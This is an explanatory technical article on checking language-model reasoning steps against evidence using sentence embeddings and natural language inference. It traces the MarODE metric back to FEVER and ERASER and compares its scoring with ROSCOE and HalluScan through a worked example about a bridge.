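# Checking Reasoning Steps Against Evidence with Sentence Similarity and Entailment

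## What does it mean for a reasoning step to be grounded in evidence?

A grounding check is an automatic test of whether a given set of documents supports a language model's text. Some grounding checks examine the model's written reasoning one step at a time. A program pairs each step with the most similar sentence in the documents, then runs a second model to decide whether that sentence supports the step, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers call the pairing "evidence alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values.

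A reasoning trace is the sequence of steps that a model writes to reach an answer. In their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish the trace from the query before it (the question, plus any retrieved documents) and the answer after it. A step is usually a sentence or a numbered line. Splitting a trace at sentence ends or blank lines is easy but crude, because models differ in how much they put in a line.

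Benchmarks mostly score only the final answer, so they miss errors in the reasoning behind it. Lee and Hockenmaier cite results on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, where 51.8% of the traces with a correct answer contained an error. Using *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark with human labels on every step, Pham, Le and Luu found that models that reason over documents also reach correct answers through steps their sources do not support. People use traces to debug models, to teach, and to run agents that call tools. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) that in those settings one wrong step can spoil what follows even when the final answer is right.

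### Grounded steps

Pham and colleagues define groundedness relative to the references a model received. A step is grounded (their term is "context-faithful") if every claim it introduces either has direct support in the references or follows from them alone by valid deduction. A step is ungrounded if it contradicts the references or adds something they do not contain.

The deduction may combine passages. Suppose one passage names Mario Bava as the director of the film *Rabid Dogs* and another gives Bava's birthplace as Sanremo. The step "The director of *Rabid Dogs* was born in Sanremo" is grounded, though neither passage contains it. Multi-premise steps like this are hard to check with a method that looks up one sentence per step.

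In a GRACE trace about Bava, the references gave no place of death. The model's output included this caveat, followed by a guess of Rome, based on the film being Italian and the only Polish embassy in the references being there. The annotators marked the step ungrounded, since the references did not support the guess even with the caveat.

### Truth, validity and process faithfulness

A step can be true without being grounded in the evidence. One GRACE question was about the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team is headquartered. The passages linked Majstorović to the club IF Brommapojkarna. The model wrote that the club is based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and went on to the correct answer, Stockholm Arlanda. Bromma is a district of Stockholm, but that fact isn't in the passages, so the annotators marked the step as failing.

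But they passed a later step in the same trace that repeats the claim that the club is based in Stockholm. They may have judged that it introduced nothing new, or found enough support in one passage's mention of a "Stockholm rival". Either way, the definition's boundary is less clear than its wording suggests, and a program that scores each step without the earlier ones cannot determine whether a step "introduces" anything.

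A step can also be grounded and false. Albert Einstein died in 1955, but if a document misprinted the year as 1965, the step "Einstein died in 1965" would still be grounded in that document.

*FaithRL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to reason from references, makes this separation in its prompts. The model that checks steps is told to "ignore world knowledge", while the model that does the reasoning may use the references or its own knowledge. A true step from memory can therefore follow the reasoning prompt and still get a zero from the checker. Whether an ungrounded step is a fault depends on the task. In GRACE, for example, it would be a fault because the models were told to use only the references.

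Validity concerns the inference, and Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish it from grounding with an example about Einstein's death. If the query gives the year as 1955, the step "Einstein died in 1965" is ungrounded because it conflicts with the query. If earlier steps have established that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, the same step is invalid because 1879 plus 76 is 1955.

A reasoning step can be logically valid but ungrounded if one of its premises is invented. For example, if we guess that Bava died in Rome, and we know from a reference that the Polish embassy is there, we can validly deduce that Bava died in a city with a Polish embassy. The step is still ungrounded because it relies on a guess. Validity also matters, though, because the GRACE definition counts a bad deduction from good references as ungrounded. According to one passage in the benchmark, almost all advances in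 genetic research give rise to ethical dilemmas. A model changed this to a claim about every advance, so the step was ungrounded.

A reasoning trace is process-faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. The literature uses "faithfulness" for both this property and grounding, which causes confusion, but a step can have one without the other. In another GRACE trace, the source text records that the French won the Battle of Borodino and that the Russian army withstood it, but the model concluded that the Russians had won. If that misreading produced the answer, the step is process-faithful but ungrounded. A different model might answer "the French" from memory and then write a sentence citing the passage, in which case its step would be grounded but not process-faithful.

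Nwadike and colleagues describe a simple test of process faithfulness, which is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes too. If the tidy sentence is edited to name the Russians and the model still answers "the French", the trace is weak evidence of how the model got there. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead train a classifier on the model's hidden states, the numbers that its layers compute while it writes. Their classifier needs no source documents, whereas a grounding check uses the documents and the text of the trace, without access to the model's computation.

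### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

To find the sentence that might support a step, a program needs a measure of how close two sentences are in meaning. An embedding model provides one. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers, the sentence's embedding, in such a way that similar sentences get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow from the origin, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

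cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides this sum by the lengths of the arrows, so only their directions affect the result.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "The French won the battle" has the embedding (3, 4), "France was victorious" has (4, 3), and "The embassy is in Rome" has (4, −3). Drawn as an arrow, each embedding has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. The cosine for the two sentences about the battle is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. The cosine for the first sentence and the one about the embassy is (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0, which means their arrows are at a right angle. Arrows pointing in opposite directions would have a cosine of −1.

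*Semantic Textual Similarity*, a documentation page for the open-source embedding library Sentence Transformers, gives cosine similarities from a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. "The new movie is awesome" scores 0.8939 against "The new movie is so great" and 0.0543 against a sentence about a dog in a garden. "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" score 0.6660, and it is hard to tell from the number alone whether one is evidence for the other.

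Good sentence embeddings take special training. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) found that averaging the outputs of BERT, a language model Google researchers released in 2018, made poor sentence embeddings. Across seven datasets of human similarity ratings, the rank correlation between cosines and ratings averaged 0.55, worse than the 0.61 from averaging GloVe vectors, an older kind of word embedding. They then trained BERT on about a million labelled sentence pairs, running the same network on both sentences and adjusting it until the two embeddings together predicted the pair's label, which raised the average correlation to 0.75.

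### Natural language inference

The labels on those million pairs came from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. There are three possible verdicts. Take the premise "The French won the Battle of Borodino":

- "There was a battle at Borodino" gets the label entailment, since the premise guarantees it.
- "The French lost at Borodino" gets contradiction, since both cannot hold.
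- "Napoleon caught a cold at Borodino" gets neutral, since the premise leaves it open.

For grounding, only entailment counts as support. A contradiction label roughly corresponds to a step that fails the GRACE definition by conflicting with the source, and a neutral label to one that fails by adding to it. The match is rough because the definition covers all the references, while an NLI label covers only one premise. Another sentence in the document might support or contradict the claim about Napoleon's cold.

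NLI models learn the labels from examples. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which Bowman and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), contains 570,000 pairs. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), crowd workers received an image caption as the premise and wrote hypotheses for each of the three labels. A later corpus, MultiNLI, used the same procedure on premises from a wider range of written and spoken English. The labels depend on ordinary judgement about what a sentence conveys, so annotators can disagree. For the hypothesis that a happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella, three of five annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, and the corpus records the pair as neutral.

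A trained model returns a probability for each label. It computes three raw scores, then applies a function called softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three. Hugging Face's *DeBERTa v3 base mnli fever anli*, the documentation page for one such model, includes example code in which the premise is a viewer's remark about first liking a movie and then finding it disappointing, and the hypothesis is "The movie was good." Suppose the raw scores are 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 3 for contradiction. The powers of e are 1, 2.718 and 20.086, which add up to 23.804, so the probabilities are 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. The probabilities always sum to 1, so a higher probability for one label means a lower total for the other two.

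### Two stages

*Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces* (Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty, 2026) presents MarODE, a metric for reasoning traces that includes a check using sentence similarity and then entailment. For each step, the program finds the evidence sentence with the highest cosine similarity to the step. An NLI model then compares the two, and the step's score rises with the probability of entailment and falls with the probability of contradiction.

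Sentence similarity is used to find a candidate evidence sentence, and entailment is used to test whether that sentence supports the reasoning step. Cosine similarity cannot test support because it is symmetric. Swapping u and v leaves the score unchanged, whereas support runs one way. For example, "The French won the battle at Borodino" entails "There was a battle at Borodino", but not the reverse. Sentences that are close in subject can also disagree, since a claim and its denial share their subject and most of their words. A natural language inference (NLI) model can tell a claim from its denial, but it needs a premise and cannot choose one from a long document by itself.

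A checker could run the NLI model on every sentence in turn, but this would be slow. An NLI model of this kind is a cross-encoder, which reads the premise and hypothesis together, so every new pair takes a new run. An embedding model reads each sentence once, and the embeddings can then be compared quickly. Reimers and Gurevych compared the two approaches for finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. Running BERT on every pair takes 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on the graphics processor they used, while computing 10,000 embeddings takes about 5 seconds. Sentence Transformers' *Cross-Encoders* suggests using both in search engines, with embeddings retrieving the top hundred candidates and a cross-encoder ranking them.

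The saving from using two stages hardly matters for a single trace. Traces in the document-based half of the GRACE test set have a median of four steps and 1,562 words of context, or about 78 sentences at twenty words each. Comparing every step with every sentence would take 312 runs of the NLI model. But Pham and colleagues generated more than 640,000 steps, from ten models answering about 15,700 questions, and if every context were that long, the full comparison would need about 50 million runs. Two stages would need 640,000 runs of the NLI model and about 1.9 million embeddings, since all ten traces for a question share the same documents and each document sentence is embedded only once.

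## What did the method take from ERASER and FEVER?

Nandi and colleagues credit MarODE's evidence check to ERASER, a benchmark for models that point to the text behind their predictions, and to systems for FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. They say this work "aligns reasoning steps with supporting sentences" and refines the match with NLI. That description roughly fits FEVER systems, though they check single claims instead of reasoning steps, and it fits ERASER less well.

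### ERASER's rationales

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven datasets in which people marked the parts of a text, called rationales, that support the right answer. For a film review labeled "negative", the rationale might be "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat."

The texts range from sentence pairs averaging 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) to clinical trial reports averaging 4,761. The others, which fall between these in length, are film reviews, yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, commonsense questions, questions whose answers depend on several sentences, and a subset of FEVER. DeYoung and colleagues measured annotators' agreement on the rationales for six of the datasets. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

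A model can also produce a rationale for its prediction, and ERASER has several scores for how well it overlaps with the human one. Suppose the annotator marked words 11 to 20 of a review and the model picked words 13 to 22. The two passages share 8 words and cover 12 in total, so their "intersection over union" is 8/12, or 0.67. Anything above 0.5 counts as a match. A stricter score works word by word. Here, 8 of the model's 10 words are right (precision) and the model picked 8 of the annotator's 10 (recall), so F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.8. For models that give every word an importance score instead of picking a passage, DeYoung and colleagues vary the cut-off for counting a word as part of the rationale and take the area under the resulting precision-recall curve.

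Overlap shows that a rationale looks right to people, but the model may have ignored that passage when it made its prediction. To test for this, DeYoung and colleagues run the model again on altered inputs. Let x be the full input, r the rationale, x∖r the input without the rationale, and m(·)ⱼ the probability the model gives to class j, the class it predicted for the full input. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

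sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Suppose a model gives the film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.35 when the sentence about the plot and jokes is removed, and to 0.85 when only that sentence is kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores are good, because the probability should fall a lot without the rationale but only a little with the rationale alone. If the rationale were instead "The film runs for two hours", the probability might be 0.89 without it and 0.50 with it alone. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.01 and sufficiency 0.40, which are both bad.

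ERASER's sufficiency score is easy to misread because lower is better. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) therefore reports one minus the size of the change in probability, so that higher is better. It also departs from ERASER by masking one cited feature at a time, because its system cites tens of features per patient and deleting them all would remove most of the input. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, calls ERASER's two measures "widely adopted".

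A rationale can match the one a person would give without being what most affects the model's prediction. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which a model uses to combine information from its input words, with LIME, which estimates each word's influence by perturbing the input. Attention weights matched the human rationales better (area under the curve of 0.417 against 0.280), but removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence in its prediction more (comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129).

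One ERASER baseline resembles a grounding check. A BERT model picks sentences as the rationale, and a second BERT model makes the prediction from them. DeYoung and colleagues trained both models on human rationales. On the FEVER subset, which has only supported and refuted claims, the pair reached an F1 of 0.877 for the verdicts and 0.835 for matching the human rationales.

### FEVER's claims and pipeline

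*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from sentences in the introductions of Wikipedia pages, then altered them, for example by negating them, swapping one entity for another or making them more specific. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label.

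FEVER's verdicts resemble the three NLI labels, but NotEnoughInfo is a judgement about all of Wikipedia rather than about a single premise. The guidelines were cautious about refutation. For example, Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo for "Shakira is Canadian" when given a Wikipedia sentence that calls her a Colombian singer, because a person can have two citizenships.

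About 17% of FEVER claims need several sentences of evidence combined. For example, to check "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA," a reader needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that describes that county as the most populous. A step in a reasoning trace that depends on several premises has the same structure.

The baseline system has three stages:

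1. **Document retrieval.** The program represents the claim and each page as a TF-IDF vector, in which an entry is large if a word or word pair is frequent in that text but rare elsewhere. It keeps the five pages with the highest cosine similarity to the claim.
2. **Sentence selection.** It ranks the sentences on those pages by TF-IDF similarity to the claim and keeps five.
3. **Verification.** It joins the five sentences into one premise, and an NLI model chooses the verdict.

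*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) defines the main measure, the FEVER score, as the share of claims for which a system returns both the right verdict and adequate evidence. For a supported or refuted claim, adequate evidence means at least one complete set of evidence sentences. A system that labels the Rodney King claim "Supported" but returns only the sentence about the riots gets no credit for that claim. A NotEnoughInfo claim needs no evidence.

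In the original experiments, the baseline gave the right verdict for 50.91% of test claims, but scored only 31.87% when the evidence also had to be right. The three verdicts were equally common in the test set, so a program that always answered NotEnoughInfo would have scored 33.33%. Finding evidence was the main difficulty. In a sample of 961 errors, the baseline had found no correct evidence in 58%, and had found suitable evidence but misclassified the claim in 14%.

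Two of these experiments are relevant to grounding checks. When Thorne and colleagues removed sentence selection and gave the NLI model whole pages, verdict accuracy on the development set fell from 52.09% to 41.57%, so selecting sentences improved accuracy as well as saving computation. They also found that an NLI model trained only on the Stanford corpus of image captions had an accuracy of 38.54%, even when given the right evidence sentences. The same type of model trained on FEVER reached 80.82% or 88.00%, depending on how they simulated evidence for the NotEnoughInfo examples. NLI models have improved a lot since then, but the second result is a reason to test an off-the-shelf model on the kind of text it will check.

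### Trained matching

Twenty-three teams entered the 2018 shared task, a competition on a new set of FEVER claims. The baseline scored 27.45% on these claims, and the winner scored 64.21%. A slightly revised version of the winning system, presented in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (Nie, Chen and Bansal, 2018), scored 64.23%.

All three stages use the same kind of neural network. It takes two texts as input and compares every word of one with every word of the other. For each word, it builds a summary of the most relevant words in the other text, then computes its output scores from these summaries.

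- For document retrieval, a keyword search over page titles finds about eight pages per claim. The network then ranks those with ambiguous titles, such as "Savages (band)".
- For sentence selection, the network gives each sentence one score for keeping it and one for discarding it. Softmax turns these into a probability. The program drops sentences below a threshold and keeps at most five of the rest.
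- For verification, the network takes the selected sentences, joined together, as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. It also receives the probabilities from sentence selection, which indicate how relevant each sentence is.

Nie and colleagues trained the selector on the FEVER annotations, using the recorded evidence as positive examples and other sentences from the retrieved pages as negative ones. Its evidence recall on the development set was 86.79%, compared with 75.65% for TF-IDF. The gap was much wider on claims that shared fewer than two words with their evidence, where recall was 81.44% compared with 51.01%. These figures predate Sentence-BERT, so they don't show how a trained selector would compare with modern sentence embeddings.

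Recall was high, but only 36% of the selected sentences were recorded evidence. The verifier still performed well with the extra sentences. Lowering the selection threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 let in more irrelevant text, but the FEVER score on the development set rose slightly, from 66.15% to 66.49%.

Some FEVER systems chose evidence without a trained selector. The original baseline used TF-IDF similarity, and the team that came second in the shared task matched keywords. According to Thorne and colleagues, other teams ranked sentences by similarity scores, including the cosine similarity of embeddings from ELMo, an early language model. Selecting evidence by cosine similarity therefore has a precedent in FEVER, though not in the system that Nandi and colleagues cite.

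### How fact-checking research scores evidence now

All the evidence in FEVER comes from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so a program can easily score a system's evidence by checking whether it returned the same sentences as the annotators. This doesn't work for AVeriTeC, a later dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the open web, where many pages may report the same fact and different facts may refute the same claim. If a claim attributes a statement about masks to Dr Fauci, one source might show that someone else said it and another that the statement is wrong.

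The first AVeriTeC shared task, in 2024, used a word-matching metric, Hungarian METEOR, to compare evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) notes that systems could raise their scores by submitting duplicate evidence. *Ev2R* (2026), by Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, proposes a two-part replacement.

In the first part, a language model splits the retrieved evidence and the annotators' reference evidence into separate facts, then checks whether the other text supports each fact. Suppose the reference supports three of the five retrieved facts, and the retrieved evidence supports three of the four reference facts. Precision is 3/5 = 0.60, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. In the second part, an NLI-style model uses the claim and the retrieved evidence to estimate the probability of the correct verdict. If that probability is 0.90, the Ev2R score is the average of 0.67 and 0.90, or about 0.78.

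The second part handles evidence that is sound but differs from the reference. One claim they analyze is that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by its diaspora. The retrieved evidence ranks it sixth, and the reference ranks it seventh. Both refute the claim, but a comparison of their facts finds a mismatch.

Akhtar and colleagues tested Ev2R against 278 human ratings of evidence from AVeriTeC systems. Ev2R with GPT-4o had a rank correlation of 0.500 with ratings of whether the retrieved evidence leads to the same verdict as the reference, compared with 0.152 for ordinary METEOR and −0.029 for Hungarian METEOR. Ev2R's correlation is clearly better, but still only moderate. Averaged over AVeriTeC and two Wikipedia datasets, the verdict model alone did slightly better on this measure than the full score (0.411 against 0.381), which is unsurprising because it was trained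 to predict verdicts.

The shared tasks have adopted only the recall component of Ev2R. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) explains that a verdict in the 2025 task counted only if the evidence score passed a threshold. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025) reports a winning score of 33.17%. The winners had come third the year before with much the same system and think the new scoring may partly explain their rise.

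*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to claims that combine text and images. It sets the evidence threshold at 0.3 and uses the open model Gemma-3-27B as the judge. The best system scored 0.5455 and the baseline 0.1136. The FEVER score's central rule is therefore still in use, but a language model now decides whether the evidence is adequate.

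*TSVer* (2025), a benchmark for checking claims against time-series data, applies Ev2R's fact comparison to the written justifications for verdicts. This is closer to scoring reasoning, but it still needs a reference justification.

### What carried over to reasoning traces

The table compares two FEVER systems with the evidence check in MarODE.

| | Thorne and colleagues (baseline) | Nie and colleagues | Nandi and colleagues (MarODE) |
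|---|---|---|---|
| Text to check | One claim | One claim | Each step of a trace |
| Sentence selection | TF-IDF similarity | Trained network | Cosine similarity of embeddings |
| Sentences kept | Five | Up to five | One |
| Training data for the NLI model | FEVER | FEVER | MultiNLI |
| Output | Verdict and evidence | Verdict and evidence | Score averaged over the steps |

MarODE takes a lot from FEVER. It uses the same sequence of selecting evidence and then running an NLI model, with the evidence as the premise and the text being checked as the hypothesis. Its similarity threshold also corresponds to the cut-off that Nie and colleagues apply to their selector's probabilities.

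ERASER contributed much less. Both projects link a model's output to particular sentences, and ERASER's pair of BERT models selects sentences before classifying. But an ERASER rationale is an extract from the input, so it cannot contain a claim that is missing from the input. Reasoning steps need a grounding check because a model writes them freely. MarODE uses none of ERASER's metrics. It has no human rationales to measure overlap with, and it doesn't rerun the model on altered inputs. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure what influenced a prediction, so they are closer to tests of process faithfulness than of grounding.

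MarODE's new contribution was to run this kind of check on every step of a trace and average the results into a graded score. Reasoning steps are harder to check in isolation than FEVER claims, because FEVER annotators were instructed to write about a single fact, name the entity directly and avoid pronouns. A step such as "So he was born there too" may follow the first rule but breaks the other two, and an NLI model given only this step and one evidence sentence cannot identify who "he" is.

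Keeping only one sentence is also a step back from the FEVER systems. It rules out full evidence for the 17% of claims that need several sentences, and if the selector's first choice is wrong, the NLI model has no other sentence to use. Nie and colleagues could use an imprecise selector because the right sentence only had to be in the top five.

MarODE also lacks the FEVER score's requirement that a correct verdict come with correct evidence. This requirement lowered the original baseline's score by 19 percentage points. Some of the rejected evidence was valid but missing from the annotations, so bad evidence caused only part of that drop. MarODE has no reference evidence, so it cannot detect when it has paired a step with the wrong sentence.

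## How is a step matched to a sentence and scored?

By default, MarODE's final score for a trace is the plain average of three component scores, one of which comes from the evidence check. The coherence component measures how often random walks that favour similar steps move between neighbouring steps of the trace. The quality component measures how little the steps repeat each other's words and whether neighbouring steps tend to entail rather than contradict each other. Both components use only the text of the trace, so a trace can score well on them even if the documents don't support it.

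### The procedure

Nandi and colleagues compute the evidence score as follows:

1. Split the trace into its steps, R0 to RK, leaving out the final verdict.
2. Compute an embedding for every step and every evidence sentence with the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2.
3. For each step, find the evidence sentence with the highest cosine similarity to it.
4. Check whether that similarity exceeds a threshold, θ.
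5. If it does, run the NLI model deberta-xlarge-mnli on the evidence sentence and the step, and compute the step's score from the resulting probabilities: E = 0.5 + λe·P(entail) − λc·P(contradict). A result below 0 becomes 0, and a result above 1 becomes 1.
6. Average the scores over all K + 1 steps.

The weights λe and λc determine how far entailment raises the score and how far contradiction lowers it.

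The trace is easy to split because Nandi and colleagues prompted their models to write each step on its own numbered line. R0 restates the claim, the later steps reason from the evidence, and the last line gives the verdict.

R0 counts towards the average, which can be a problem when the claim is false. In one of the prompt's examples, the claim is that a Georgia election worker threw away a ballot, and R0 is "Claim says Georgia worker threw away ballot." If a model left out "Claim says", the step would conflict with the evidence and could get a low score, although the model had only restated the claim as instructed. The verdict doesn't count, so a trace that shows a claim to be false gets the same evidence score whether it ends with "Supported" or "Refuted".

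The embedding model is general-purpose. According to Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, its developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of texts, and it runs five times faster than the best model in its family. Nandi and colleagues chose it for its speed and its performance on similarity and retrieval tasks. The NLI model is Microsoft's *deberta-xlarge-mnli*, which has 750 million parameters.

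The meaning of "evidence sentence" is less clear. In *Markovian ODE-Guided Scoring for Offline Reasoning Trace Evaluation*, the front page of the released code, the GitHub user ojasiiitd describes scripts that collect the text of fact-check articles and store it as a list of paragraphs, but doesn't mention splitting the paragraphs into sentences before matching.

The difference could raise or lower the scores. A paragraph may contain all the premises of a multi-premise step, which gives the NLI model a better chance of recognising the support. But a paragraph's embedding has to represent everything in it, which makes a match on one detail harder to find. By default, the embedding model also ignores any part of a paragraph beyond the first 256 word pieces, according to Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*.

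### The missing values

The procedure requires values for θ, λe and λc, but neither Nandi and colleagues nor the documentation of the released code gives them. The usage example from ojasiiitd creates a default configuration, which presumably contains the values, but the page doesn't list its settings. The package's PyPI page, *Markovian ODE-guided evaluation for reasoning traces*, has no project description. Anyone who wants to reproduce the published scores would have to look for the values in the source code.

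Nandi and colleagues also don't specify a score for a step whose best match falls below the threshold. They write that a step above it receives a "base alignment score", the 0.5 in the formula, which the NLI probabilities then adjust. This suggests that a step below the threshold gets 0, but a program could also give it 0.5, since nothing is known about it, or leave it out of the average. Their formula for the whole metric has no threshold, so it uses the NLI model to score every step.

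### A worked example

Suppose the evidence consists of three sentences:

- The bridge opened in 1932.
- The council closed the bridge to lorries in 1987 after an inspection.
- Varga led the inspection.

A model writes a trace of four steps. The cosines and probabilities in this table are invented, as are the threshold of 0.5 and the weights of 0.5 used to compute the scores.

| Step | Highest cosine | P(entail) | P(neutral) | P(contradict) | Score |
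|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.990 |
| The council closed the bridge to lorries in 1978 after an inspection. | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.035 |
| Varga's inspection led to the lorry ban. | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.540 |
| Lorries used the bridge for 55 years. | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.500 |

The step with the wrong date, for example, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.035. The four scores add up to 2.065, so the evidence score for the trace is 0.516.

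A careful reader would probably find one error in this trace, the date 1978. The step about the opening copies the evidence verbatim. The step about Varga combines two evidence sentences and takes "after an inspection" to mean "because of an inspection", as most people would. The step about the 55 years subtracts 1932 from 1987, assuming lorries could use the bridge from the start.

The NLI model handles the copy and the wrong date well. It returns "neutral" for the other two steps because it compares each step with only one evidence sentence, and no single sentence mentions both Varga and the lorry ban, or both 1932 and 1987.

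The mean depends heavily on the threshold and on how the program scores steps below it. If the threshold were 0.6 and steps below it got 0, the "55 years" step would fall from 0.500 to 0 and the mean would drop to 0.391. That step is a sound deduction, but it would score lower than the step with the wrong date, which would stay at 0.035. If steps below the threshold got 0.5 instead, the mean would stay at 0.516, and if the program left them out of the average, it would be 0.522. If the threshold were 0.8 and steps below it got 0, the step about Varga would also get 0, and the mean would be 0.256.

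The weights make less difference in this example. Setting both to 1 gives scores of 1, 0, 0.58 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.520. Doubling only the weight on contradiction gives a mean of 0.499. The weights would matter more in a trace where the NLI model's probabilities were less extreme, because large weights push the scores for moderate probabilities to the ends of the scale. For example, a step with a 0.55 probability of entailment and a 0.05 probability of contradiction scores 1 when both weights are 1, but 0.75 when both are 0.5.

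### What a neutral verdict earns

When both weights are 0.5, the formula has a simpler form. The three probabilities add up to 1, so

0.5 + 0.5·P(entail) − 0.5·P(contradict) = P(entail) + 0.5·P(neutral)

The formula gives full credit for entailment, half for a neutral verdict and none for contradiction. In the bridge example, the step about Varga scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.54. Clipping has no effect with these weights because the result is always between 0 and 1.

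Half credit is generous if the aim is to find ungrounded steps, because an invented step is ungrounded but can still receive it. Suppose the model had written "The inspection found cracks in two piers" instead of the step about the 55 years. This step is an invention, since the evidence mentions no cracks. But it shares a subject with the evidence and doesn't contradict it, so its cosine and probabilities could be the same as those for the 55 years: 0.55, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. Both steps would then score 0.500, and no choice of threshold or weights could separate them. A trace consisting entirely of such inventions would have an evidence score of about 0.5, slightly below that of the bridge trace.

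*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false or unsupported model output, uses a similar procedure but gives no credit for a neutral verdict. A language model first splits a response into self-contained claims, which should help with pronouns. For each claim, the program finds the most similar passage in the context and runs an NLI model on the pair. The hallucination score is one minus the mean probability of entailment. For the bridge trace, the mean is (0.98 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.29, so the hallucination score is 0.71.

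This rule is closer to the GRACE definition because it gives a step credit only for support. But it also scores correct reasoning lower. The deduction about the 55 years contributes only 0.05, hardly more than the 0.02 from the step with the wrong date. MarODE's formula separates the two steps clearly, giving them 0.500 and 0.035.

The better rule depends on what causes most of the neutral verdicts in the traces. Half credit is too lenient if most come from invented claims, and no credit is too harsh on careful traces if most come from deductions over several sentences. Neither rule can separate the two cases, because the NLI model returns "neutral" for both. Giving the model more of the evidence at once, as the FEVER systems did, could let it recognise a valid deduction.

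### The same trace under ROSCOE

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced 18 metrics for reasoning traces. Some use sentence similarity and others use NLI, but ROSCOE doesn't combine the two in one formula as MarODE does. Two of the metrics are relevant to grounding.

The first uses only cosine similarity. For each step h, the program finds the most similar source sentence s and rescales the cosine so that it lies between 0 and 1:

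alignment(h) = (1 + highest cos(h, s)) / 2

The metric, Faithfulness-Step, is the mean of these values over all steps. With the invented cosines, the four steps of the bridge trace get 1.000, 0.975, 0.850 and 0.775, so the mean is 0.90.

The alignment value is a poor measure of grounding in this example, although Golovneva and colleagues describe it as one. The step with the wrong date scores higher than both deductions because changing two digits leaves a sentence very similar to the original. The rescaling also makes low similarities look moderate. The sentences about a new movie and a dog in a garden, mentioned earlier, have a cosine of 0.0543, which becomes 0.53.

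Golovneva and colleagues reduced this weakness by taking SimCSE, an existing sentence-similarity model, and training it further on reasoning datasets. The training moved the embedding of each source text closer to that of a correct chain of steps and away from that of a version with errors added. With such a model, the wrong date might have a lower cosine. If it were 0.60 instead of 0.95, the step's alignment would fall to 0.80, but the mean for the trace would still be 0.86. When Nandi and colleagues ran ROSCOE for comparison, they used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 instead of this model.

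The other metric uses only NLI. The program pairs every step with every source sentence, computes the probability of contradiction for each pair and takes the largest:

source consistency = 1 − largest P(contradict)

Golovneva and colleagues take the maximum because they consider a contradiction anywhere in the chain a failure of the whole argument. The bridge trace has four steps and three evidence sentences, which makes 12 pairs. If the highest probability of contradiction among them is the 0.95 for the wrong date, the trace scores 0.05.

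So the same trace scores 0.90 on one ROSCOE metric and 0.05 on the other. The metrics measure different things, and every step is on the subject of the source, but one step contradicts it. MarODE's 0.516 combines similar information into a single number, so readers can't tell from it that the trace contains a contradiction.

MarODE's single match can miss a contradiction if it retrieves the wrong sentence, and checking every pair avoids this problem. But the ROSCOE metric ignores entailment, so an invented step about cracks in the piers, with a contradiction probability of 0.05, would barely lower the score.

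Some of ROSCOE's other metrics address gaps in a check that only looks for evidence matching each step. Informativeness-Step also finds the most similar step for each source sentence, so a trace that leaves out much of the source gets a lower score. The Hallucination metric compares steps with both the source and a reference solution, and penalises a step only if it is unlike both. For example, if the reference solution for the bridge question included the 55 years, the metric would not penalise that step. This only works where someone has written a reference solution.

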